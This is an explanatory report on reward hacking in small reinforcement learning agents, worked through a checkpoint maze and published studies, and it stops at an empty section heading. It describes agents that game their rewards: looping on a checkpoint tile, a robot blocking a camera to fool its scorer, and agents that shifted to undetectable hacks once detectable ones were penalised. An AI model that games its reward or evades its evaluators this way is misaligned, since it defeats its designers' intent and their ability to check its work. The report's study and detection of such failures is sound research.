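# Identifying unintended behaviours in a small reinforcement learning agent and tracing them to its reward

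## The agent, its reward and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. A human designer writes the rule that assigns reward to events, and training then produces the agent's behaviour. Sometimes the agent learns behaviour that earns a lot of reward but that the designer did not intend.

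The best-known case is a boat-racing agent described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It was trained on CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

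CoastRunners is a full video game, and nobody can list all its situations or compute how the best possible player would behave, so it is hard to learn much from it beyond the anecdote. In a small enough world, an experimenter can list every situation, compute the best behaviour, and retrain the agent fifty times with the reward changed.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalised as Markov decision processes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes such a process as a loop. At each time step $t$, the agent receives the current state, $S_t$, and chooses an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and the next state, $S_{t+1}$. In a maze, the state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are moves to the four neighbouring cells. The state must contain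 everything about the past that affects the future.

An episode is one run from a starting state to a state that ends it, such as the exit of the maze. A trajectory is the ordered record of an episode's states, actions and rewards. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in every state. Training changes the policy. Once training stops, the policy usually stays fixed, and anyone can run it repeatedly and watch what the agent does.

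The agent's task is to maximise the return, which adds up future rewards and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward on the next step counts in full, and a reward on the sixth step counts for $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent, of its value. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to a discounted total of $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. Because this total is finite, we can compare an agent that never finishes with one that does.

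Changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best even when every reward stays the same, though designers tend to think of it as a technicality. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny test environments for safety problems, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) defined the tasks without discounting, then trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 as "an optimization trick". This is common practice, but it means the agent maximises a quantity that is not quite the one in the task description.

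The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return from the start of an episode. The action value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The optimal action value, $Q^{\star}(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent instead acts optimally after taking $a$. An optimal policy takes the action with the highest $Q^{\star}$ in every state. Some learning algorithms estimate action values and choose the action with the highest estimate, while others adjust the policy more directly.

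Value and reward are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto give the example of a grid of 25 cells in which the agent loses a point for bumping into an edge. One special cell gives the agent 10 points whenever it leaves, then moves it near the bottom edge. For an agent that moves at random, with a discount factor of 0.9, that cell has a value of only 8.8, because the agent often bumps into the edge afterwards. A second special cell gives 5 points but has a value of 5.3, since it moves the agent to a place where it can expect to gain more than it loses. These figures are exact up to rounding, because the values of the 25 cells satisfy 25 linear equations that a computer can solve immediately.

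### A reward made of terms

Few designers want only one thing from an agent. The usual approach is to write down a quantity for each wish and add the quantities together:

$$R(s,a,s') = w_1 r_1(s,a,s') + w_2 r_2(s,a,s') + \dots + w_n r_n(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows, each $r_i$ is a reward term and each $w_i$ is its weight.

*Lunar Lander*, a standard practice problem in the widely used Gymnasium library of environments, uses such a sum as its reward. The agent has to land a small spacecraft on a pad. The state is eight numbers (position, velocity, angle, spin, and whether each leg touches the ground), and the agent can fire one of three engines or do nothing. It gains points for getting closer to the pad and for slowing down, and loses points for tilting. It gains 10 points for each leg on the ground, and loses 0.03 for each frame it fires a side engine and 0.3 for each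 frame it fires the main engine. A safe landing adds 100 points at the end, and a crash subtracts 100.

This reward can be validly divided into different numbers of terms. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the same environment that reports the parts of the reward separately, has four: landing or crash, "shaping", main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. "Shaping" includes distance, speed, tilt and leg contact. Anyone who wants to attribute a behaviour to one term therefore has to say first how they divided the reward, because a coarse division can group the responsible term with others.

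The sum carries over to returns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the value of a policy as

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$. The reward enters this formula linearly, so doubling the weight of a term doubles that term's contribution to the value of every policy. What comes out of training does not move so smoothly. The same policy can remain the best over a wide range of weights and then lose its place to a completely different one after a tiny further change.

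Judging an agent requires a second score, separate from the reward it learns from. Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a "performance function", which captures what the designer wants and which the agent never observes. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, likewise trained agents on one reward and evaluated them on another. This report calls the score the agent learns from the training reward, and the score the designer judges it by the intended reward. A training reward that stands in for something else is a proxy. The two scores can contain the same terms but weight them differently, so comparing only the lists of terms can miss the difference. Pan and colleagues describe a traffic controller whose intended reward combines commute time with acceleration (a stand-in for emissions), while the proxy gives acceleration too little weight.

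### What "small" means

An agent counts as small here if it is practical to retrain it many times. Examples include agents trained in a gridworld or in Lunar Lander, and simulated walkers, which are jointed bodies in a physics simulator that earn reward for moving forward. Even walkers can behave unexpectedly. Skalse and colleagues mention that better optimisation led the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to cartwheel, which beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

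The experiments of Leike and colleagues give a fair idea of the scale. Their grids are at most 10 by 10 cells, their networks have two hidden layers of 100 units, and each agent trained for a million steps. They repeated every training run with 20 different seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness, so runs with different seeds are independent repetitions. They then dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs to get steadier averages. This is defensible for comparing learning curves, but it would be a mistake for measuring how often a behaviour occurs, because the discarded runs may be exactly the ones in which the agent behaved differently.

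When retraining takes little compute, an experimenter can train fifty agents with different random seeds and count how many show a behaviour. They can then remove one reward term, train fifty more agents and count again. They can also place a trained agent in any state and see what it does.

Gridworlds have finitely many states and known rules, so a computer can find $Q^{\star}$ to any desired precision. This shows which behaviour the reward favours before any agent is trained. If the trained agent then behaves differently, the reward alone can't explain it. Lunar Lander and the walkers have continuous states, so $Q^{\star}$ can't be tabulated exactly for them, but retraining their agents still takes little compute.

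Leike and colleagues report that their small agents needed a fair amount of tuning before they maximised even the visible reward well, so some odd behaviour in a gridworld is just poor learning. Good behaviour in a small agent also does not guarantee much about a larger one with the same reward. Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks in simulators of traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. For four of the nine proxies they tried, behaviour changed abruptly as the agents grew more capable. In one traffic task, the smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, while the larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed of the other cars, which the proxy measured, but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

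### The checkpoint maze

The worked example is a gridworld small enough to reason about by hand. The agent starts on one side of a checkpoint tile and the goal lies on the other side, 6 steps beyond the tile. The tile fills the only passage, so the agent has to cross it. The discount factor is 0.95, and the training reward has three terms:

| Reward term | When the agent receives it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
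| Goal | On entering the goal, which ends the episode | +10 |
| Checkpoint | On every entry to the tile from another tile | +1 |
| Step | On every step | −0.1 |

A step onto the checkpoint tile therefore gives a total reward of 0.9, and the step into the goal gives 9.9. The agent gets no checkpoint reward for staying on the tile or bumping into a wall beside it. Only reaching the goal ends an episode. In practice an experimenter has to cut off a run that never reaches the goal, but the calculations treat the run as if it continued.

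The designer wants the agent to reach the goal quickly, and each reward term has a sensible purpose. The step penalty encourages speed. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a maze robot that earns 1 point for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, because escaping after ten steps scores the same as escaping after ten thousand. The checkpoint reward gives an untrained agent some reward along the way, since it moves more or less at random and may take a very long time to reach a distant goal by chance.

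Sutton and Barto warn against that encouragement. They write that a chess program should earn reward for winning, not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. The reward should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it.

After training, the agent in the maze walks to the checkpoint tile, then steps off and back onto it forever, never reaching the goal.

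At this discount factor, looping is worth slightly more than finishing, because the agent receives the goal's reward only once but can collect the tile's reward every second step by stepping on and off. The weights alone would not have revealed this, since the goal's reward is ten times the tile's. Lunar Lander has a safeguard that the maze lacks. According to Gymnasium's version notes, the agent gains 10 points when a leg touches the ground and loses them when the leg lifts off again, so bouncing earns nothing from that term. The maze's designer could also have made the tile give its reward only once per episode. This would complicate the state slightly, because it would have to record whether the agent had already collected the tile's reward; otherwise two situations with different futures would look identical to the agent.

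The maze closely resembles a published environment, the boat race, which Leike and colleagues built as a gridworld copy of the CoastRunners problem. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while a hidden performance function measures its net clockwise progress around the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns the same reward as circling the track. Both learning algorithms they tried ended up stepping back and forth.

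Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained ten small agents in the same boat race environment, using clockwise progress itself as the reward. All ten followed the track. They then gradually altered each network's weights in directions that kept the arrow-tile reward roughly constant while making the agent's actions as different as possible. Three of the ten ended up oscillating around a single arrow with no net progress, which shows that a good reward score can reveal very little about the behaviour behind it. Unlike the checkpoint maze, the boat race gives good and bad behaviour equal reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why an agent settled on oscillating.

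### Three questions

In the maze, watching one replay is enough to tell whether the agent is doing something unintended. A designer who watches only the training curve could miss the behaviour, because reward rises and levels off as it would for an agent that had learned the task.

"The agent loops on the tile" is clear enough for conversation but too vague for counting. Some agents might circle twenty times and then walk to the goal, and others might take a longer loop through the neighbouring cells. Deciding whether these count as the same behaviour requires a rule that can be applied consistently to other agents.

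The checkpoint reward is the obvious explanation for the looping, and the arithmetic supports it. But whether looping is worth more than finishing also depends on other values, including the step penalty and the discount factor. Finishing is worth more if the step penalty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, or if the discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.95. At a discount factor of 0.5, looping is worth more again, because a goal 6 steps away then counts for very little. An agent that never happened to reach the goal during training might also loop on the tile, even under a reward that favoured finishing, because it has no experience of the 10 points at the goal. In a replay, this agent would look the same as one that loops because looping is worth more, but lowering the checkpoint reward until finishing is worth more might fix only the latter.

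## What makes a behaviour unintended

The maze's designer would object to both kinds of looping agent for the same reason, even though the causes differ. Using separate words for what the designer did not write and what the designer did not want helps to sort out such cases.

### Emergent and unintended

Here, a behaviour is emergent if no reward term or line of code specifies it. It is unintended if the designer would reject it on seeing it. The looping in the checkpoint maze is both emergent and unintended. The checkpoint term rewards the agent for entering the tile, but nothing in the reward or the program specifies stepping off and on again.

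Other definitions of emergence include surprise. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, call a system emergent when the designer describes its parts in one language, an observer describes its overall behaviour in another, and the observer finds the link between the two non-obvious despite knowing the design. They concede that people are easily surprised, and that emergence can fade as engineers gain experience. This definition is awkward for tracing a behaviour to its cause, because the looping would stop being emergent as soon as somebody did the arithmetic that explains it.

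*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also treats surprise as a fact about the experimenter, and warns that hindsight makes almost any outcome look predictable. Its anecdotes come from evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs that score well on a "fitness function", the equivalent of reward here.

One of the anecdotes shows that an emergent behaviour can be welcome. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which is a fast way to move for a short time. After Sims closed that loophole and several others, the creatures found many other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. Nobody wanted to remove these gaits, even though they had not been specified either.

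A behaviour can also be unintended without being emergent. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which students train an agent on a 5 by 5 grid and edit its rewards. If a student sets the reward for falling into a pit to +20, the best policy is to head for a pit. If the student typed that value by mistake, the behaviour would be unintended but not emergent, because a reward term explicitly rewards it.

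### Five cases

The table lists five ways an agent can end up doing something its designer did not intend, each with an invented example set in the checkpoint maze.

| Case | How it might look in the maze | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent loops on the tile because looping is worth more than finishing | Training reward is high and intended reward low, and the exact best policy for the training reward does the same thing |
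| Goal misgeneralisation | The goal always lay to the right in training; the designer moves it to the left, and the agent still walks straight to the right | The agent did well on both scores in training, and now competently does something that scores badly on both |
| Exploited simulator bug | The agent slips through a wall by pushing into a corner | The behaviour breaks a rule the designer meant to enforce, and disappears when someone fixes the bug and leaves the reward alone |
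| Incomplete learning | The agent loops because it never reached the goal in training | Another policy earns more training reward, and more exploration or training removes the behaviour |
| Costless habit | In a wider maze, the agent always takes the left of two equally long routes | Forcing the other choice leaves the training reward unchanged, and agents with other seeds have other habits |

Incomplete learning is easy to mistake for reward hacking. In Jueng's grid, the goal gives 10 points and is eight moves from the start, each step subtracts 0.1, and a pit normally subtracts 10 points and ends the episode. When students change the pit's reward to +5, the agent dives into pits because it hasn't explored enough to find that going to the goal is still the best policy. At the tool's discount factor of 0.95, walking to the goal is worth about 6.4 from the start, while walking into the nearest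 pit is worth about 4.0. If the pit's reward is +20, walking into it is worth about 16.9 and becomes the best policy. The behaviour looks the same in both versions, so Jueng has students compare it with the exact best policy before they diagnose the cause. A simulated walker that stands still because it never learned to step would also count as incomplete learning.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a behaviour as goal misgeneralisation only if, in the new situation, the agent still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they count as a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

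Their Monster Gridworld meets both conditions. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all destroyed early, and these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even though the reward was correct throughout. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

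To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, an experimenter can score the new trajectory with the training reward. The score will be high if the agent is reward hacking and low if it is misgeneralising. This check takes a line of code in a gridworld but can be impossible elsewhere. Shah and colleagues could not decide whether a language model's advice on shoplifting was a case of goal misgeneralisation, because they did not know how human raters had scored such answers during training.

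The categories overlap, and another example from Shah and colleagues falls into two of them. An agent that learns continuously, without resets, earns reward for chopping trees, which regrow faster when more of them are standing. It became good at chopping, cut down nearly all the trees, and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, since "chop as fast as possible" fitted all the agent's earlier experience. But further training corrected the behaviour, so by the table it is also incomplete learning. When they set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero, the agent still cut down all the trees, and further learning could not help after that.

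For simulator bugs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. If a fixed list of actions also produces it, the fault is in the simulator and the agent merely found it. Sims's creatures, for example, flew because a flaw in the collision code threw them into the air when they knocked two corners of their own bodies together. Pan and colleagues found a less obvious example in an Atari game, where some agents exploited a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level while they collected reward for surviving without shooting.

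The line between the simulator and the reward is not always clear. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that used a physical model of the forces between atoms as its fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the programmers asked why the physics model had allowed it. Both descriptions are correct, because the model was also the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, also separates agents that game the training signal from agents that break the constraints of their environment, but describes its categories as somewhat overlapping.

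Agents in gridworlds often develop habits that don't reduce their reward, because several actions are often equally good. When Jueng checks a trained agent against the exact solution, any of the equally good actions counts as correct. Comparing the agent with one that moves at random can also reveal behaviour that needs no explanation. In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on long episodes still picked up shields after the monsters were gone, but only about as often as a random agent did by chance.

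The boat race gridworld is harder to classify. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much reward as racing, so by that test it is a habit that loses no reward. Yet the designer would certainly reject it, and most people would call it reward hacking. A formal definition has to specify how to classify behaviours that earn the same reward as the intended one.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues define a relation between two rewards, without reference to any particular agent. Rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

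$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers the score on the other. A tie on either score is not enough, so the two ways of playing the boat race do not by themselves make its rewards hackable.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, these two rewards are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower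 on the true reward.

The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns more proxy reward than one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time (1 against 0.5), but less true reward (1 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This follows because a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, $F^{\pi}$. We can think of a reward as a direction in the space of visit counts, and of a policy's value as how far along that direction the policy lies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small shift in visit counts raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Since action probabilities vary continuously, there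 is always a policy that produces this shift.

So any training reward that ranks even one pair of policies differently from the intended reward is hackable, unless one of the rewards is constant. This still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the training reward, or only those that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold if we consider only a finite set of policies. For the deterministic policies of a finite world, there is always some unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one, though the designer's own training reward may not be unhackable.

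To apply this to the checkpoint maze, we need an intended reward. A reasonable choice is the training reward without the checkpoint term. From the moment the agent first stands on the tile, looping forever is worth about 7.7 on the training reward and −2 on the intended reward, while walking to the goal is worth about 7.2 on both. The pair is hackable because the two rewards rank these behaviours in opposite orders.

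Halving the checkpoint reward to 0.5 lowers looping's score to about 2.9 on the training reward, and an agent that learns properly will then finish the maze. The pair is still hackable. A policy that, on the tile, bumps into a wall 99 times out of 100 and otherwise sets off for the goal scores about −0.5 on both rewards, so looping scores higher than it on the training reward but lower on the intended one. No sensible training run would end with either policy, but the definition requires only that they exist.

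Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict", and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition is symmetric. A policy with a very low proxy score and a very high intended score also makes a pair hackable, though an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not establish whether the trained policy is harmful or even beneficial. The theorem is therefore a reason to check the behaviour of any agent with an imperfect reward, including a small one, but it can't show that a particular agent has done anything wrong.

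### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a definition of reward hacking that fits the cases people complain about. They want it to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. For example, an agent trained on the negative of the intended reward would perform terribly, but they would not call that reward hacking. They also want a threshold for how poor the results must be, because a mediocre agent has not necessarily hacked its reward.

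Their solution is to choose a reference policy, which they call the base policy, to represent the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The training reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the intended reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for the proxy, earns less intended reward than the reference policy does:

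$$J_{\text{intended}}(\pi) < J_{\text{intended}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the maze, an obvious reference policy is to walk straight to the goal. The two rewards differ only at the step onto the tile during that walk, so their correlation is close to 1. The looping agent earns −2 and the reference earns 7.2, so the looping agent is hacking. When the checkpoint reward is halved, the best policy is the reference policy, so there is no hacking. This matches ordinary judgement better than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, which treats the two mazes alike.

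Under this definition, whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. An agent that circles the tile twenty times and then finishes scores about −0.8 on the intended reward. This is a clear case of hacking compared with the straight walker, but an improvement on an agent that moves at random in a plain corridor, which scores about −1.1. If the reference never reaches the goal, its intended reward is −0.1 on every step, and the correlation is undefined because that reward never varies. Anyone who uses this definition should therefore name the reference policy before looking at the trained agent.

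Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In the tomato-watering gridworld, an agent can stand in a sprinkler where all the plants appear watered, and the proxy rewards it for doing so. The reference policy earned 5.86 of intended reward, while agents that optimised the proxy earned 2.35. In a traffic simulator, intended reward fell from −2,280 to about −57,000. In the other three environments (a pandemic, insulin dosing and a language model), the proxy also correlated positively with intended reward, and optimising it also brought intended reward below the reference policy's. Most of these environments were already known for reward hacking, so the results are good evidence that the definition covers familiar cases, but weaker evidence of how often it would produce false positives or false negatives in a new environment.

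### Three faults in a reward

Neither definition identifies what is wrong with the reward. Pan and colleagues distinguish three faults, which they illustrate with traffic:

- Misweighting: the proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions, as with the traffic controller whose proxy underweights acceleration.
- Wrong ontology: the proxy measures the same idea by a different quantity, such as average vehicle speed in place of commute time.
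- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speed on highways alone and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

The checkpoint maze could be an example of any of them. If the intended reward has no checkpoint term, the checkpoint's weight should be zero, so the fault is misweighting. If the designer cared about progress towards the goal, the number of entries to a tile is the wrong quantity to reward. If the tile is seen as a measure of progress, the fault is that it measures progress in only one place. The label therefore depends on how the designer states the intention, but it is still useful because each fault has a different repair. The designer could lower the weight, reward something other than repeated entries, or measure progress along the whole route.

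### Whether an intention can be measured

All of this assumes that designers have a definite intention to compare the agent with, and a sceptic could object that they rarely do. They know roughly what they want, they disagree with each other, and they discover some of their preferences only when an agent violates them. Ronald and Sipper describe engineers who want smart machines to do things they cannot really specify, and who can only say "I will recognize it when I see it".

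One way to decide whether a behaviour is unintended is to write down the intended reward before training. An experimenter can then calculate whether the agent does badly by that reward, and anyone who thinks it misstates the intention can say which part they would change. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) presents an environment built on this principle. Its training reward differs from the intended reward by design, so an experimenter can measure exactly how much a repair reduces the gap.

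When nobody can write a score for the intended behaviour, a judge can watch the agent's trajectories instead. Several judges can test the claim "I will recognize it when I see it" by rating the same recordings without knowing what the agent was rewarded for. Sometimes watching is enough to show that a behaviour is unintended. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment meant to evolve jumping creatures, in which the score was the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Scores improved nearly tenfold, but when the researchers looked at the creatures, they saw tall poles that tipped over and swung their feet into the air.

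Both methods can fail, however. A written intended reward is itself a proxy for what the designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large learned model of human preferences as the intended reward for their language model, but they did not train on it directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. This risk is small in the maze, where the designer wants little beyond a quick arrival, but it grows with each thing the designer wants but leaves out of the score.

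Judges can reject good behaviour that they don't yet understand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke so many conventions with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind as saying that the move turned out to be brilliant and helped win the game. A judge who saw only the position after that move might well have rejected it. Showing judges the whole trajectory, including how it ends, is safer.

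Judges can also accept bad behaviour because they can't see the problem. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned model that scored it. The risk is greatest when the judge's verdicts feed back into training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which only some kinds of reward hacking were detectable. Agents penalised for the detectable hacks ended up with a high rate of undetectable ones. An intended reward or a judge is therefore most trustworthy when it has had no influence on how the agent was trained or chosen. Training fifty agents and keeping the one with the highest intended reward already makes that reward a weaker test of the chosen agent.

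## Scores that show the agent is doing something else

An intended reward that the agent never trains on can also show when an unintended behaviour began. Experimenters usually save copies of the agent's network at intervals during training. They can run each copy for a few episodes and score the same trajectories with both the training reward and the intended reward. Both scores tend to rise while the agent is learning something useful. If the training score keeps rising while the intended score falls, the agent has probably found a way to earn reward that the designer did not want. The copies saved around the time the scores diverged are the ones to replay.

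In the checkpoint maze, the first signs can be very small. Suppose the agent first learns to walk to the goal, then learns to step off the tile and back on once before finishing, and then adds more and more of these loops. Its discounted scores, counted from the moment it first stands on the tile, would be:

| Extra loops before finishing | Training return | Intended return | Goals reached per episode |
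|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.21 | 7.21 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.26 | 6.31 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.42 | 3.51 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.67 | −0.82 | 1 |
| Never finishes | 7.74 | −2.00 | 0 |

The training return rises by about 7 percent from the first row to the last, while the intended return falls by more than 9 points. The rise is easy to mistake for a small final improvement. The number of goals reached stays at 1 until the agent stops finishing, so a designer who counted only goals would notice the problem very late. Counting entries to the tile would reveal the first extra loop, because the agent enters twice instead of once. Event counts like this are useful even when nobody has written down an intended reward.

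The choice of plot matters too. Many training tools report the total undiscounted reward for each episode and limit the episode's length. If the limit comes 100 steps after the agent first reaches the tile, going straight to the goal from there earns 9.4, and looping until the end earns 40. The plotted score therefore more than quadruples as the agent switches to looping, while the number of goals reached falls to zero. A score of 40 alone should worry the designer, who can work out beforehand that walking from the tile to the goal earns only 9.4.

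Averages over seeds can hide the difference between a mild problem and a severe one. The average intended return is about 5.4 if a fifth of the agents loop forever and the rest finish at once, and 5.5 if every agent makes two extra loops before finishing. Plotting each seed separately distinguishes these cases.

If both scores fall together, training has probably become unstable. If both stay low, the agent may not have learned the task. An agent whose goal will misgeneralise can score well on both throughout training, so this method can't detect the problem in advance.

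### What happens as agents become more capable

In their experiments on network size, Pan and colleagues scored every agent on both rewards. They varied the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. For five of the nine proxies, the intended reward fell as the networks grew. Three of these were in traffic: too small a penalty for lane changes, average speed in place of commute time, and speed measured only near the merge. The fourth was a reward for epidemic policy that ignored political cost, and the fifth was for insulin dosing. In all but the insulin case, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour.

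The insulin result depends heavily on the choice of intended reward. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, so the treatment cost more overall at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a doctor concerned only with health would call the same agent an improvement.

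The car that stops on the ramp is a clearer failure. Counting the cars that merged would have revealed it, much as counting goals does in the maze.

In the epidemic simulator, the agent with the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the one with the smaller network. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on both things the proxy measured. But it imposed the strictest rules when the public could see few signs of illness, and the proxy left out the political consequences.

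Sometimes unintended behaviour does not show up in the training score. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the intended reward fell. Increasing the rate of random testing in the epidemic simulator, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

They also varied training time in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the agent flies a plane over a river. The intended reward was for surviving while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but further training lowered the intended one. Yet this proxy was one of the four that did not lower the intended reward when the networks grew. A proxy can therefore pass a test on larger networks and still fail after longer training.

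The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the intended reward was the game's score. Larger networks mostly did well on both rewards, because they shot less but survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. The exceptions were the agents that exploited the frozen plane, and a log of the plane's position would have been enough to identify them.

A proxy reward that correlates strongly with the intended reward early in training can still lead to hacking, so checking the correlation in advance is not a reliable way to screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 trajectories, for a copy of the agent saved in the first 1 percent of training and for the copy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower in the later copy but still high, and only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed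 had a negative correlation. Hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive.

### Comparing a suspect agent with a trusted one

If nobody can compute the intended reward, an experimenter may still have a trusted agent, one whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, to test whether a trusted agent can help to identify bad ones. They ran each suspect agent and, at regular points along its trajectory, compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted agent in the same state. They measured the distance between the two distributions using either the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance. A suspect's anomaly score was either the average distance over the trajectory or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

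The table shows how often a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen problematic agent than to a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Task | Agents (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one area | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
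| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60 percent on at least one task. On the task that produced the stopped car, the two averages do little better than guessing. The best detector varies by task, and an experimenter without an intended reward has no obvious way to know which one to use.

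The samples are also tiny. The first task has 7 problematic agents and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so the gap between 81.0 and 76.2 percent comes from a single pair. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic agents found. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first task, the same as a rule that flags all ten agents. One of the researchers labelled the agents by their intended reward and left out the ambiguous ones, so a real set of agents would probably be harder to sort.

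The average and the range of the distance both measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from a trusted agent's, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is bad. Suppose that in a maze the trusted agent walks straight to the goal, and each agent always takes the same action in a given cell. On the tile, a looping agent steps back while the trusted agent steps forward, but on the neighbouring cell both step onto the tile. The looping agent's average distance is therefore half the maximum, and its range is the full maximum. In a wider maze, a harmless agent that takes the other of two equally long routes may disagree with the trusted agent only at the fork, which makes its average distance small but gives it the same range as the looping agent. The average works better here, but it would do badly at spotting an agent that makes one disastrous move in a long episode.

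### Hidden scores, and safe scores by accident

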